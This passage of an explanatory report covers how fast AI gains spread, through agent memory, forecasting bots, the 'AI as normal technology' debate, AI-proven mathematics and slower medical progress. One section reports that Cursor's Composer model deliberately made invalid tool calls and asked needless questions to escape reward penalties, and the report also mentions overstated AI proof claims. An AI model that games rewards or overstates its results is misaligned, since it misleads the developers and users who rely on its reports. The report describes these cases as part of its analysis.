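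In earlier work, the same method raised the success rate of an agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro from 46.7% to 53.9%. Ye and colleagues' newer agent surpassed that without memory, scoring 55.3% on the same tasks with GPT-5-mini and a better harness. *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) found that stored instructions help weaker models more consistently than stronger ones. On one group of office tasks, these instructions added 14.2 points for a small Gemma model and 3.1 for GPT-5.4.

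Most stored instructions may contain little that a better model couldn't work out. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) attributes 65.7% of the effect of such instructions to keeping agents on a reliable procedure and only 4.5% to supplying facts.

Elaborate memory systems don't reliably beat simple ones. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) gave agents sequences of related problems, such as 40 questions about an unfamiliar database whose tables changed halfway through. GPT-5.4 captured 20.1% of the available improvement when it kept its full history, at $18.40 per run. With the memory system ACE, it captured 8.6% and cost $62.80. Mem0, another memory system, did as well as the full history for about the same price. The best result was 25.4%, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history, so current agents learn from experience but miss most of what they could learn.

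### Wrong signals and lost corrections

A system can also learn to raise its score without doing better work. Cursor originally discarded training examples in which its model, Composer, had used a tool incorrectly. Composer learned to make an invalid tool call on purpose when it was likely to fail a task, which let it avoid the penalty for failing. Part of the reward also depended on Composer's edits, and it learned to avoid risky edits by asking unnecessary questions. Cursor fixed both problems by changing the reward.

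They argue that this kind of gaming is harder to get away with among real users than in a simulated test, because users notice when the work doesn't get done. That is plausible for a programming agent that stops editing, but less convincing for faults the user can't see. A programmer may keep an edit that contains a security hole, and a customer will rarely complain when an insurer pays an excluded claim. Cursor itself caught the unnecessary questions by monitoring how often Composer made edits.

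Many companies never complete the feedback loop. Mukesh Bansal, who runs NuPlay AI, gives an example in the Hindustan Times. A retailer's AI agent treats a damaged item as an ordinary change of mind and applies the wrong refund rule. An employee corrects the case, but nobody records why. Weeks later the agent makes the same mistake with another customer. In the failure model, this retailer has completed no cycles, even if its staff correct errors every day.

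Bansal wants a person to approve every change before it goes live, especially in claims, underwriting and credit, and says this isn't a bottleneck. It may not be one if approval takes an hour. But if approval takes a month, halving the failures takes at least seven months, and the insurer has to decide whether preventing errors this way is worth the delay.

### Forecasting systems, and how long a lead lasts

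A small firm can use a fast feedback loop to improve an AI forecasting system built on somebody else's model. The software around the model, called a harness, searches the news, divides a question among several agents and combines their answers into a probability. To test a change to the harness without waiting months for events to unfold, firms give the system only the information available on some past date and ask it about something that has since happened. They can then change the instructions and run the same question again as often as they like, the Hindustan Times reports.

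With questions that take four months to resolve, the seven cycles in the failure model would take over two years. Replaying past questions could cut that to days, but if the AI model learned the outcomes in training, a replay will make the system look better than it is.

On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting tournament, for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth. Users of Metaculus, the website that runs the tournament, had put the chance of a bot winning that season at 15%, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot alone, spending less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. He beat four startups that had raised over $15 million between them. Luck plays a large part in a single tournament, but the result suggests that a good forecasting harness is cheap to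 build.

Specialised systems are still ahead of general models. In November 2026, Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that models such as ChatGPT and Claude were only about six months behind them. Around late 2025, Metaculus had estimated that a forecasting harness was worth nine months of progress in general models. The two figures may not be comparable, so they are weak evidence that the lead is shrinking.

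A specialist firm with a six-month lead may stay ahead for longer if it moves its harness to the newer model. Poetiq moved its puzzle system to Claude Opus 4.5 and reported similar accuracy at about twice the cost. But a firm that doesn't update its system can lose its lead very quickly. In December 2025, the month ARC Prize verified Poetiq's 54%, OpenAI reported 54.2% for GPT-5.2 Pro, according to IntuitionLabs. ARC Prize expected model makers to build general refinements of this kind into their own products.

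The benefit therefore depends on how long the loop takes to build. An insurer with a similar six-month lead that built its harness in four months would benefit for two months before a general model caught up with that version, but if building took eight months, it would have done better to wait for the general model.

Feedback loops also help forecasters only on questions that resolve soon enough to learn from. Nobody can yet check how well these systems forecast events decades away. Forecasters can also learn the wrong lesson from past questions when a trend changes. Alexander writes that in the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. OpenAI announced its result on one of those problems, Navier–Stokes, in September.

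A lead should last longer when it depends on information that model makers don't have, such as an insurer's own rules. Mantic, a British forecasting startup, gives its system paywalled specialist data. Stored lessons can also remain useful when the model changes. When Tablan and colleagues gave Mistral Large the lessons stored by an agent using Claude Sonnet 5, its success rate on the same banking requests rose by 22 points. Claude Sonnet 5 gained about seven points from the lessons stored by an agent using Mistral Large.

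## Why do some researchers expect the transfer to take decades?

Some researchers think AI will take decades to change the economy because organisations must rearrange their work around it, and better models do little to speed that up. The history of electricity and simple arithmetic about bottlenecks both support this view. The argument is weaker for new firms that can design their work around AI from the start.

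The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean that AI is like electricity or the internet, which changed the world gradually. They offer the phrase as a description of current AI, a prediction and a recommendation, so they expect slow change partly because they think people should choose it. They describe what they see as the median outcome but don't assign probabilities.

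These researchers agree with the forecast that models aren't the main constraint, but draw nearly the opposite conclusion about speed. Both views could be right. If most people expected an effect after 30 years and it came after 20, it would have come sooner than expected and still taken decades.

### Four stages

Narayanan and Kapoor separate invention (new AI methods), innovation (products built on them), adoption (decisions to use the products) and diffusion (the wider changes that let the products yield benefits). In his slides for the World Bank, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan gives each stage its own measure and obstacles.

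| Stage | Example from software | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods and capabilities | Language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding into the same ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Trials that give only some people the tool | Models that are capable but unreliable |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning time and safety |
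| Adaptation | Software tailored to each user | Economic statistics | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

A better model helps an insurer most in the first two stages. The insurer still has to decide who may approve a payment and persuade the claims department to give up a form it has used for 15 years.

The early stages also depend on the later ones, because developers need to see how products fail in use. In *Lab vs. Life* (2025), Steve Newman illustrates this by comparing two systems that improve through feedback, the chess program AlphaZero and self-driving cars. AlphaZero surpassed every human player after three hours of playing against itself, because it could test itself in millions of games on a computer. Self-driving cars have taken about two decades, because each version has to go through careful trials on real roads.

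### Caution where mistakes are costly

In areas such as medicine, adoption is partly slow on purpose. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a tool from the health software company Epic that was meant to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Regulators, professional bodies and the threat of lawsuits all delay tools like this, and a higher test score doesn't remove the reason for the delay, because a tool can do well in tests and still fail in hospitals.

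Narayanan thinks the consequences of errors explain much of where AI agents work today. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), Cotra and Narayanan discuss why a tool that writes research reports is more useful than one that shops online. A user can discard a bad report but has already paid for a bad purchase. In his July conference keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan said an agent can currently have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working where the stakes are high, and running without a person. For instance, an insurer could let a general-purpose agent prepare large payments if a person approves them.

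Narayanan's team also measured reliability separately from accuracy, including whether an agent gives consistent results, handles small changes and detects its own failures. Across about two years of models from three leading companies, accuracy rose sharply but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. If that pace continued, fully automated work would lag far behind the benchmarks. But the trend covers only about two years, and he told Cotra that closing the gap doesn't logically have to take long.

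### How factories took forty years to benefit from electricity

A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine, which turned long shafts running through the building. Belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. Warren Devine (1983) explains in *From Shafts to Wires* that owners had to put machines where the shafts could reach them, and that the whole system kept turning even when only a few machines were working.

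At first, many factory owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts, which changed little about how the factory worked. The larger gains came once they gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-storey buildings and stop one machine for repairs without stopping the others.

The economic historian Paul David traced the electrification of American factories in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the factories' mechanical drive in 1899 and took roughly another two decades to reach half. Electrification had little effect on manufacturing productivity before the early 1920s, four decades after the first central power station opened.

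Narayanan compares the owners who kept their shafts with companies that hope to use AI agents as drop-in replacements for workers. He expects the real gains to come from reorganising work. In July 2026 he said this had barely begun, even in software engineering, which adopted AI early.

But part of the forty-year delay had causes that may not apply to AI. David attributed much of it to owners having no good reason to scrap old factories that still worked well enough, whereas an insurer can change how it handles claims without rebuilding its offices. Motors and power supplies also improved a great deal over the period, so part of the delay was a wait for better technology. Electrification shows that reorganisation can take decades, but it gives no reason to expect AI to take equally long.

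### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation can also make a company look less productive before it looks more productive. Suppose an insurer has 100 staff who each settle 1,000 claims a year. The insurer takes ten of them off claims for a year to redesign the process around AI. The other 90 settle 90,000 claims, so output per employee falls to 900. Two years later, all 100 are back on claims and settle 130,000 a year, or 1,300 each.

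Productivity dips and then climbs, forming a rough J on a graph. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson (2021) called this pattern *The Productivity J-Curve*. In the first year, the ten staff produced a better process, but the statistics count their wages and not the value of that process, so measured productivity is too low. Later, measured productivity grows too fast, from 900 to 1,300, because the insurer's output includes the benefits of an investment that the statistics never recorded.

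The three economists tried to correct American productivity figures for the hidden investment that went with computer hardware and software. Their corrected level of total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital used to make it, was 15.9% above the official one by the end of 2017.

The J-curve makes weak early results hard to interpret. An insurer whose redesign will fail reports the same 900 claims per employee in the first year as one whose redesign will succeed. Anyone who attributes poor productivity figures to hidden investment therefore needs separate evidence that the investment is good, such as one department that has finished its redesign and settles claims faster. Without that evidence, they could keep using the same explanation for disappointing figures for decades.

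### What happens when AI speeds up one step

Suppose a process takes ten days, two of which go on drafting. AI makes the drafting ten times faster, so it takes 0.2 days, and the other eight days stay the same:

new time = 8 + 2/10 = 8.2 days

speed-up = 10 ÷ 8.2 ≈ 1.22

Computer engineers know the general rule as Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share *f* of the process *s* times faster, then:

speed-up of the whole process = 1 ÷ (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*)

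| Share of the time that AI speeds up | AI is ten times faster | AI is instant |
|---|---|---|
| One-fifth | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| One-third | 1.43 | 1.50 |
| Four-fifths | 3.57 | 5.00 |

The middle row matches Narayanan's estimate for software engineers. In the interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (Mounk, 2026), he divides most office work into deciding what to do, doing it and delivering the result, each taking about a third of the effort. Delivery includes testing the work, fitting it into the customer's systems and taking responsibility if it goes wrong. He says AI is compressing only the middle third. The equal split is a rule of thumb, but the arithmetic barely changes if the middle share is really 30% or 40%.

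This arithmetic supports the forecast's claim about causes. A better model that drafts a hundred times faster instead of ten shortens the process from 8.2 days to 8.02. If the insurer keeps the older model but cuts the four-day wait for approval to one day, the process takes 5.2 days. But changing the approval rule may take months of argument between departments, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor expect the gains to come slowly.

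The other steps may also take longer. If managers need an extra day to check AI drafts, the process takes 9.2 days, and if they need two, it takes longer than it did before AI. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which Narayanan and Kapoor published in September 2025, adds that earlier technology has often already sped up the easy parts of a job, leaving regulation or another outside constraint to limit how fast the work gets done. They argue that in law, both sides may use AI to produce more documents, with little benefit to anyone else.

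AI can still reduce staff time much more than elapsed time. Suppose the two days of drafting take 16 hours of work, and the other eight days are mostly waiting, with only four hours of work. AI then cuts staff time from 20 hours to 5.6, or 72%, while the customer's wait falls by only 18%. A company that mainly wants to reduce costs could gain a lot from AI long before its customers notice any difference.

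### Could AI spread faster than electricity did?

Critics have a good reason to expect faster diffusion, since AI reaches people through phones and computers they already own. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that new capabilities now reach users almost instantly, and think this has probably made diffusion slightly faster. But they distinguish having access to a capability from using it. Almost a year after OpenAI gave ChatGPT users "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day.

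That example also supports the other side. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT began choosing the right kind of model automatically, and use of thinking models rose dramatically after a year in which access alone had not had that effect. Users had nothing to learn, which fits the forecast's claim that better harnesses can shorten the lag. But the increase doesn't show that anyone's work changed, because a claims handler who gets a more careful answer may still wait four days for approval.

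Narayanan and Kapoor also cite an older study, which found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024 but that it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. By Todd's figure, that share had grown to 5.7% by the end of 2025, so the gap between access and use is closing, though use started from a low level.

Unlike electric motors, AI might also help with its own deployment. Newman suggests that a flexible enough system might adapt to a job, so companies wouldn't have to redesign the job around it. For example, an agent could write the software that connects it to an insurer's records and test a new procedure on last year's claims. Narayanan replies that many obstacles lie outside the model. Companies have to pass on unwritten knowledge, and useful applications are often illegal until the law changes.

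theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the whole dispute depends on whether AI can eventually do everything people do, including managing other AI systems. Companies could capture unwritten knowledge, on this view, by paying people to record themselves at work and training models on the recordings. If that succeeds, AI could speed up far more than the drafting.

It still wouldn't speed up everything. Suppose four of the other eight days in the ten-day process are work that AI could learn to do ten times faster, and the other four are spent waiting for customers to reply or for a legal notice period to end. The process would then take 4.6 days, making it about 2.2 times faster. To speed it up much more, the insurer would have to ask customers fewer questions, or the law would have to change. How long the transfer takes therefore depends partly on how much of the remaining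 time is work and how much is waiting, which neither side has measured across the economy.

Competition is a third reason to expect faster change. Newman notes that start-ups, or countries with few rules, might adopt AI quickly and overtake more cautious rivals, as Uber did when it disregarded taxi laws. Mounk raised a related objection with Narayanan, that new companies could build themselves around AI from the start instead of reforming an old organisation. Narayanan has agreed with Cotra that running a company without AI will eventually be as absurd as running one without the internet, but he expects this to happen gradually over decades. He and Kapoor also think safety concerns will, and should, hold back firms that want to move faster.

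The history of electrification partly supports both sides. David found that the industries quickest to adopt the new motors were those growing fast enough to need new plants anyway, so building from scratch did help. But manufacturing as a whole still took decades to electrify. Newcomers probably have the most effect in software, where a few people can start a company in a week, and much less in insurance, where a new firm needs a licence, large financial reserves and customers willing to switch.

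Cotra worries that AI companies may instead use their systems mainly to speed up their own research, and put off building everyday products until those become much easier to build. Outside those companies, the effects would look small for years and then grow suddenly, so slow change today would be weak evidence about the speed of change later. Narayanan thinks this is unlikely because he believes developers have to learn from real use, but he supports rules requiring companies to disclose it if it happens.

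### What would change Narayanan's mind?

In the same conversation, Cotra asked Narayanan whether certain observations would change his view. He agreed that three of them would, and added one of his own, about skills developed in the laboratory:

- By 2025 or 2026, a fairly general personal assistant works without special setup, sends emails and books flights, and is good enough that people want to use it.
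- An agent becomes reliable enough to shop or plan a wedding, even if it is too slow and expensive to sell.
- Developers create a real-world skill mostly in the laboratory, such as drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client.
- AI companies quickly start letting their own systems make broad decisions, including what to buy and how to spend large sums.

The assistant would be the easiest for outsiders to check. Narayanan said such an assistant would mean developers had overcome about half a dozen barriers in a year or two, including unreliability, cost and attacks that hide instructions in the text an agent reads. Kapoor's App Store test came fairly close in one way, but the agent needed hours of setup and some human help. In July 2026, Narayanan still called reliability a barrier.

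He and Kapoor have since made clear that benchmark news shouldn't change anyone's view of their argument. In September 2025 they told readers disappointed by GPT-5 that their disappointment was no reason to agree with them, since they expect slow effects even if models improve quickly. They had already argued in *AGI is not a milestone* (May 2025) that no level of capability would bring sudden economic effects, because companies would still need many innovations to make use of it. Their position is consistent, but only evidence from outside the laboratory can prove it wrong, and that takes longer to collect.

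They did say in 2025 that they were more likely to be wrong if AI systems began to improve themselves, and in his July 2026 keynote Narayanan defended the argument "unless and until" such a break with the past occurs. He also said that much of AI's economic potential already exists and that companies would gradually realise it even if models stopped improving. This is very close to OpenAI's idea of a capability overhang, except that he expects the process to take a couple of decades.

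In their original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor made the narrower prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, because chance limits how well anyone can do. An AI system's victory in the Metaculus Cup counts against this, but they were thinking mainly of teams of trained forecasters using simple software.

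## How did AI get from mathematics tests to open problems so quickly?

AI moved quickly from mathematics tests to open problems mainly because general models became much stronger. Mathematics also suits them, because an open problem looks much like a test question, a computer can often check the answer, and nobody has to run an experiment. AI resolved one famous conjecture in response to a plain question, but resolving the Riemann hypothesis took weeks of direction by an expert. AI now produces proofs faster than mathematicians can read and understand them.

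### From competitions to the Riemann hypothesis

In 2023, leading models still struggled with arithmetic. By 2025, they nearly matched the world's best high-school students in math competitions, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*.

Their first results on open problems were less impressive. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom, also a mathematician, now lists on a website. In October 2025 OpenAI said that its model had solved ten open ones, but the model had found existing solutions in the literature (Korbonits, 2026, *The Verification Problem*). In December, the Swiss mathematician Johannes Schmitt reported that GPT-5 had solved an open problem without human help (The Decoder, *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help*). A month later the Cambridge undergraduate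 Kevin Barreto and a friend used two AI systems to solve an Erdős problem.

The famous results all came within six months of 2026:

| Date | Result | Produced by |
|---|---|---|
| 20 May | Unit distance conjecture disproved | OpenAI's internal model |
| 20 July | Counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture | Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, with Claude Fable |
| 8 September | Navier–Stokes problem solved | OpenAI's internal system |
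| 6 October | 722 papers released at once | OpenAI's models |
| 20 November | Riemann hypothesis proved | Alpöge, with an internal version of Claude |

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can break down. OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* constructs a flow that starts from rest and speeds up without limit in a finite time, although its energy stays bounded. OpenAI published a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, along with *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026).

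The Riemann hypothesis is that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every point where the zeta function equals zero lies on a single line. The function is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. In August, an Anthropic employee asked Claude to prove the hypothesis. Claude failed, but it proved that at least 67.2% of these points lie on the line, up from the previous best of 41.6%. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes the result. OpenAI's October papers included a proof of a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge's proof of the full hypothesis came six weeks later.

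### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs of dots can be exactly one unit apart in a drawing of *n* dots. With nine dots, a straight line gives eight such pairs and a three-by-three grid gives 12.

Erdős's own best answer was a finer grid. If neighbouring dots are a fifth of an inch apart, a dot can have 12 partners at a distance of one inch, because 3² + 4² = 5² allows diagonal steps. With a spacing of 1/√65 of an inch, it can have 16. Finer spacings can allow more partners but need more dots, so the number of partners per dot grows very slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. He thought the number of pairs one inch apart among *n* dots could never exceed *n* raised to a power that approaches 1 as *n* grows.

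OpenAI (2026) announced a proof that he was wrong. Its model replaced the flat grid with grids in higher and higher dimensions, built from more complicated number systems, and projected them onto the plane. Suppose a grid in *f* dimensions has *A*ᶠ dots and each has on average *B*ᶠ partners, where *A* and *B* are fixed numbers greater than 1. Then *n* = *A*ᶠ, and counting each pair once gives:

number of pairs = ½ × *n* × *B*ᶠ = ½ × *n*^(1 + log *B* / log *A*)

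The extra term, log *B* / log *A*, stays the same however large *n* becomes, which contradicts the conjecture. The hard part was finding number systems in ever higher dimensions for which *A* and *B* stay bounded. Number theorists had known how to do this for decades, but few people who worked on dots in the plane knew the theory.

OpenAI's staff chose the problem by running the model on a collection of Erdős problems. They used a general-purpose model, without special training in mathematics or a harness for searching through proof strategies. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, they asked it whether Erdős was right, and it produced hundreds of pages of reasoning. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) report in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* that the model generated the mathematics in one go. People then used Codex,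 OpenAI's programming agent, to improve the presentation.

OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem* describes ideas the model tried without success. For example, a high-dimensional cube gave fewer pairs than Erdős's grid, and so did a construction from roots of unity, which are evenly spaced points on a circle. The model then considered that the best arrangements might need enormously complex number systems, and treated this as a possible source of counterexamples. But the document is an edited summary, and no outside expert has seen the original output.

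Mathematicians had good reasons to miss the construction. Most believed the conjecture and spent their time trying to prove it. Will Sawin, one of the nine mathematicians who wrote the *Remarks*, points out that the natural first step is to replace Erdős's number system with another fixed one. That gives the same result whichever system you choose, so nothing suggests trying a sequence of them. Another of the nine, Jacob Tsimerman, had looked for a counterexample and given up. Melanie Matchett Wood thinks the same group would have found a counterexample if they had spent as much time looking for one as they did studying the AI's proof.

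Two OpenAI employees checked the proof first. The outside mathematicians then checked it and shortened it. Their version gave an extra term of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, which Sawin raised to 0.014 in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026). Even with that larger value, a million times as many dots would give each dot only about 21% more partners. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a Lean version of the proof in 14,831 lines, which takes two older theorems as given. A second, independent Lean version relies on the same two theorems.

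### The Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches space near each point. If it is never zero, the map can be reversed near every point, which means that two different inputs close together never give the same output. The conjecture was that the whole map could then be reversed too, so even inputs far apart would never share an output.

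This map from three numbers to three numbers is a counterexample:

F(*x*, *y*, *z*) = (*P*, *Q*, *R*), where

*P* = (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)

*Q* = *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)

*R* = 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

Its Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere. But the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give (−1/4, 0, 0), so nobody can work back from that output to a single input.

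Checking this takes a short calculation, but finding the map was much harder. The determinant of a map like this could have about 1,300 terms that vary from point to point, all of which must cancel. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao judged that a brute-force search would be highly unlikely to find the map.

Tao also explained why the map works. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. If the cubic has three different roots, any one of them could have come from the linear factor, so three different inputs give the same output. But small changes to the factors can't swap their roots, so the multiplication can still be reversed locally. The remaining step is to restrict the inputs to a space equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao could verify that step but had no fully satisfactory geometric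 explanation for it. The conjecture was still open in two dimensions when he wrote.

Alpöge announced the map on 20 July in a casual social media post. He credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work leading to the map, according to Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. This account doesn't include how detailed the instructions were or how many attempts failed, so the case is little evidence about framing. But it is a very good example of easy checking. Lean versions appeared the same day, and Ramos and colleagues verified the map independently in another proof checker, Isabelle.

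### Better models or better questions?

The unit distance result is strong evidence against the claim that framing matters more than models. The question was plain, and the harness did no special searching. OpenAI had tried its models on Erdős problems in October 2025 and found only existing solutions. Seven months later, a new model given the same kind of problem disproved a conjecture that had stood for 80 years. The two attempts weren't a controlled experiment, but the models seem to have changed much more than the framing.

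Computing power also helped, but Understanding AI's *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths* reports that the model solved the problem only about half the time, even with the largest computing budget OpenAI tested.

The same article gives the best evidence that framing mattered. Soon after the announcement, Xiao Ma, a mathematician at the University of Michigan, found that the publicly available GPT-5.5 could also disprove the conjecture if given a small hint. So the public already had a model that was nearly good enough, and nobody had asked it the right question. However, Ma already knew that Erdős was wrong, and a good hint is much easier to write once somebody has solved the problem. Timothy Gowers, another of the nine mathematicians, treats "look for a counterexample" as the first hint an expert would need, and admits that he had never thought of trying to disprove the conjecture.

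The AI critic Gary Marcus considers the proof AI-assisted rather than AI-generated, according to Computational Complexity's *Two Erdos Problems on Points in the Plane and AI* (2026). The blog's author trusts the nine mathematicians' account and calls the proof AI-generated, although people still had to verify it and clean it up.

Other results relied more on framing and search. The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026) describes how Google researchers solved nine open Erdős problems in May with an agent that proposes proofs and checks each step in Lean. OpenAI released the prompt behind another of its proofs, and the mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that most of it was there to make the model put in enough effort.

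OpenAI said it had run about 10,000 agents for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Aaj Tak's *क्या भविष्य में खत्म हो जाएगी गणितज्ञों की नौकरी?*. That equals about a century of continuous work by a single agent. Mathematicians working on the same problem asked whether OpenAI had used their unpublished research, and the company denies that it did.

Expert direction mattered most for the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). In a statement reproduced in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he says that he chose to combine two ideas from a simpler setting and guided Claude to the right analogous situation. He says Claude then supplied steps that astonished him and "far outpaced" him near the end. Claude had failed in August, when a colleague simply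 told it to attempt the hypothesis. Alpöge's direction may explain the later success, but Anthropic may also have improved the model between August and November.

These cases suggest that the progress came mostly from better models. Many expert mathematicians had worked on these problems for decades without solving them, so good direction alone was clearly not enough. Framing and search seem to have mattered most on the hardest problems, where they helped a strong model get results it had not managed on its own.

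### Why mathematics suits fast transfer

Competition questions and open problems are both precise statements that need a proof. Open problems are usually far harder, but they don't require the model to call a customer, find missing documents or guess what somebody wants. Training on competition questions is therefore good preparation for open problems, much more than training on exam questions is for handling insurance claims.

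Cheap checking makes even an unreliable model useful. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt. The chance that at least one of 300 attempts succeeds is:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

Without a verifier, a mathematician would have to find roughly three correct proofs among about 297 wrong ones. If the model writes its proofs in Lean, a computer can find the correct ones. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis runs to 17 million lines, far more than anyone could check by hand. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that members of the Lean community certified it within a day.

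Mathematicians also don't have to build anything or wait for an experiment. OpenAI announced the unit distance result about two weeks after giving the model the problem. By early July, other mathematicians had used the new technique in at least two more papers, which Tao cites in *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026).

But it doesn't show that the transfer lag is shrinking. When a model first shows that it can solve a famous open problem, the problem is already solved, so there is almost no lag between the capability and its first effect. Effects in mathematics arrived decades before many researchers expected because the capability also arrived that early.

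### Too many proofs to understand

The Indian Express' *‘Like a conversation with a fellow mathematician over coffee’* reports that OpenAI's 722 October papers fell into 372 groups of related results, and that three were later withdrawn. Computer scientist Thomas Dietterich suggested treating the papers like a notebook left by a dead mathematician, which others now have to make sense of.

Proof checkers solve only part of this problem. Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, but a person has to check that the Lean statement means what it should. Lean also can't establish whether a result is new, which OpenAI got wrong in October 2025, or whether it is important. Wood found that the AI's unit distance paper left out closely related earlier work. She also warned that it will often be easier for AI to convince people that it has a proof than to produce a correct one. That danger is greatest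 for proofs nobody has translated into Lean. Victor Wang, who helped check the unit distance proof, said the checking went smoothly in part because the final version was only a few pages long.

Understanding a proof takes longer still. According to Mint's *Zero-sum game?*, AI may produce one in hours, but people can take years to absorb it. Mathematicians value proofs largely for their ideas, which others can use elsewhere. Alpöge admits that he doesn't yet understand every argument in his own proof. The mathematician Brian Conrad criticised him for releasing it in that state, according to *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026). Conrad's former student Alessandro Masullo, who had spent nearly 12 years on a rival proof without AI, released an incomplete draft on the same day.

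People also still choose most of the problems. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics work, told The Washington Post that models "don't have broader agendas" (*For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*, 2026). This may change. Gowers expects AI to become good at building theories and asking interesting questions fairly soon. Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July and then joined OpenAI's safety team, expects it to surpass professional mathematicians at their current work "very shortly". Many of the other mathematicians Understanding AI interviewed that month were more optimistic and expected AI to complement their research in the near future.

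### What young mathematicians expect

MIT researchers Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff surveyed 268 early-career mathematicians at nearly 60 institutions and published the results in October. About 85% were graduate students and the rest postdoctoral researchers. The Algorithmic Bridge's *New Survey* reports that around 70% said their chances of staying in academic mathematics had fallen since mid-July, while 9% said they had risen.

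Aaj Tak also reports that about 76% of respondents expected AI to make permanent university posts harder to get, and a similar share felt less motivated to work on hard problems. About 69% feared that research funding would move from universities to AI companies. Many already used AI to find papers or check for errors, but 55% disliked using it for research.

The survey is good evidence that AI has changed how young mathematicians see their careers, but it is weaker evidence of how many will leave. Those most worried about AI may have been more likely to respond. However, almost all respondents answered before OpenAI's October release and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so their views may since have become gloomier. Some have already become reluctant to share unfinished research because they fear somebody will use AI to finish it first.

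## Why do gains reach laboratories and patients more slowly?

Gains reach laboratories and patients more slowly because cells still need time to grow, diseases take years to develop, and regulators want evidence from people. A computer can check a mathematician's proof within a day, but a drug company may have to wait a year to see whether patients' lungs have stopped getting worse. AI has mainly shortened the early work of choosing hypotheses and designing experiments. It has also improved what clinicians write and decide, but there is much less evidence that it makes patients healthier.

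### From a hypothesis to a patient

| Stage | What AI can shorten | What else sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Reading papers, proposing causes and molecules | Experts' time to judge the proposals |
| Experiment | Designing it and analysing the data | Living material, robots, deliveries |
| Replication | Writing the procedure, comparing results | A second laboratory's time and money |
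| Trial | Planning, finding suitable patients | How fast the disease develops, how rare the outcome is |
| Approval | Preparing documents | Legal requirements, the regulator's review |
| Use | Drafting notes, catching errors | Budgets, liability and habits |

AI helps most with the steps in the first two rows, but the trial and approval usually take longer. Even if AI produced a hypothesis instantly, it would shorten the wait for a new drug only by the time people used to spend looking for that hypothesis.

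Google's AI co-scientist, announced in February 2025, works on that first stage. Several agents running on Google's Gemini model propose hypotheses, criticise and rank them, and revise the best. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, asked it how certain pieces of DNA spread between so many species of bacteria. His team had worked on the question for about ten years and had an answer they hadn't published. Two days later, the system's top hypothesis was the same as theirs, that the DNA travels in a shell that picks up tails from different viruses.

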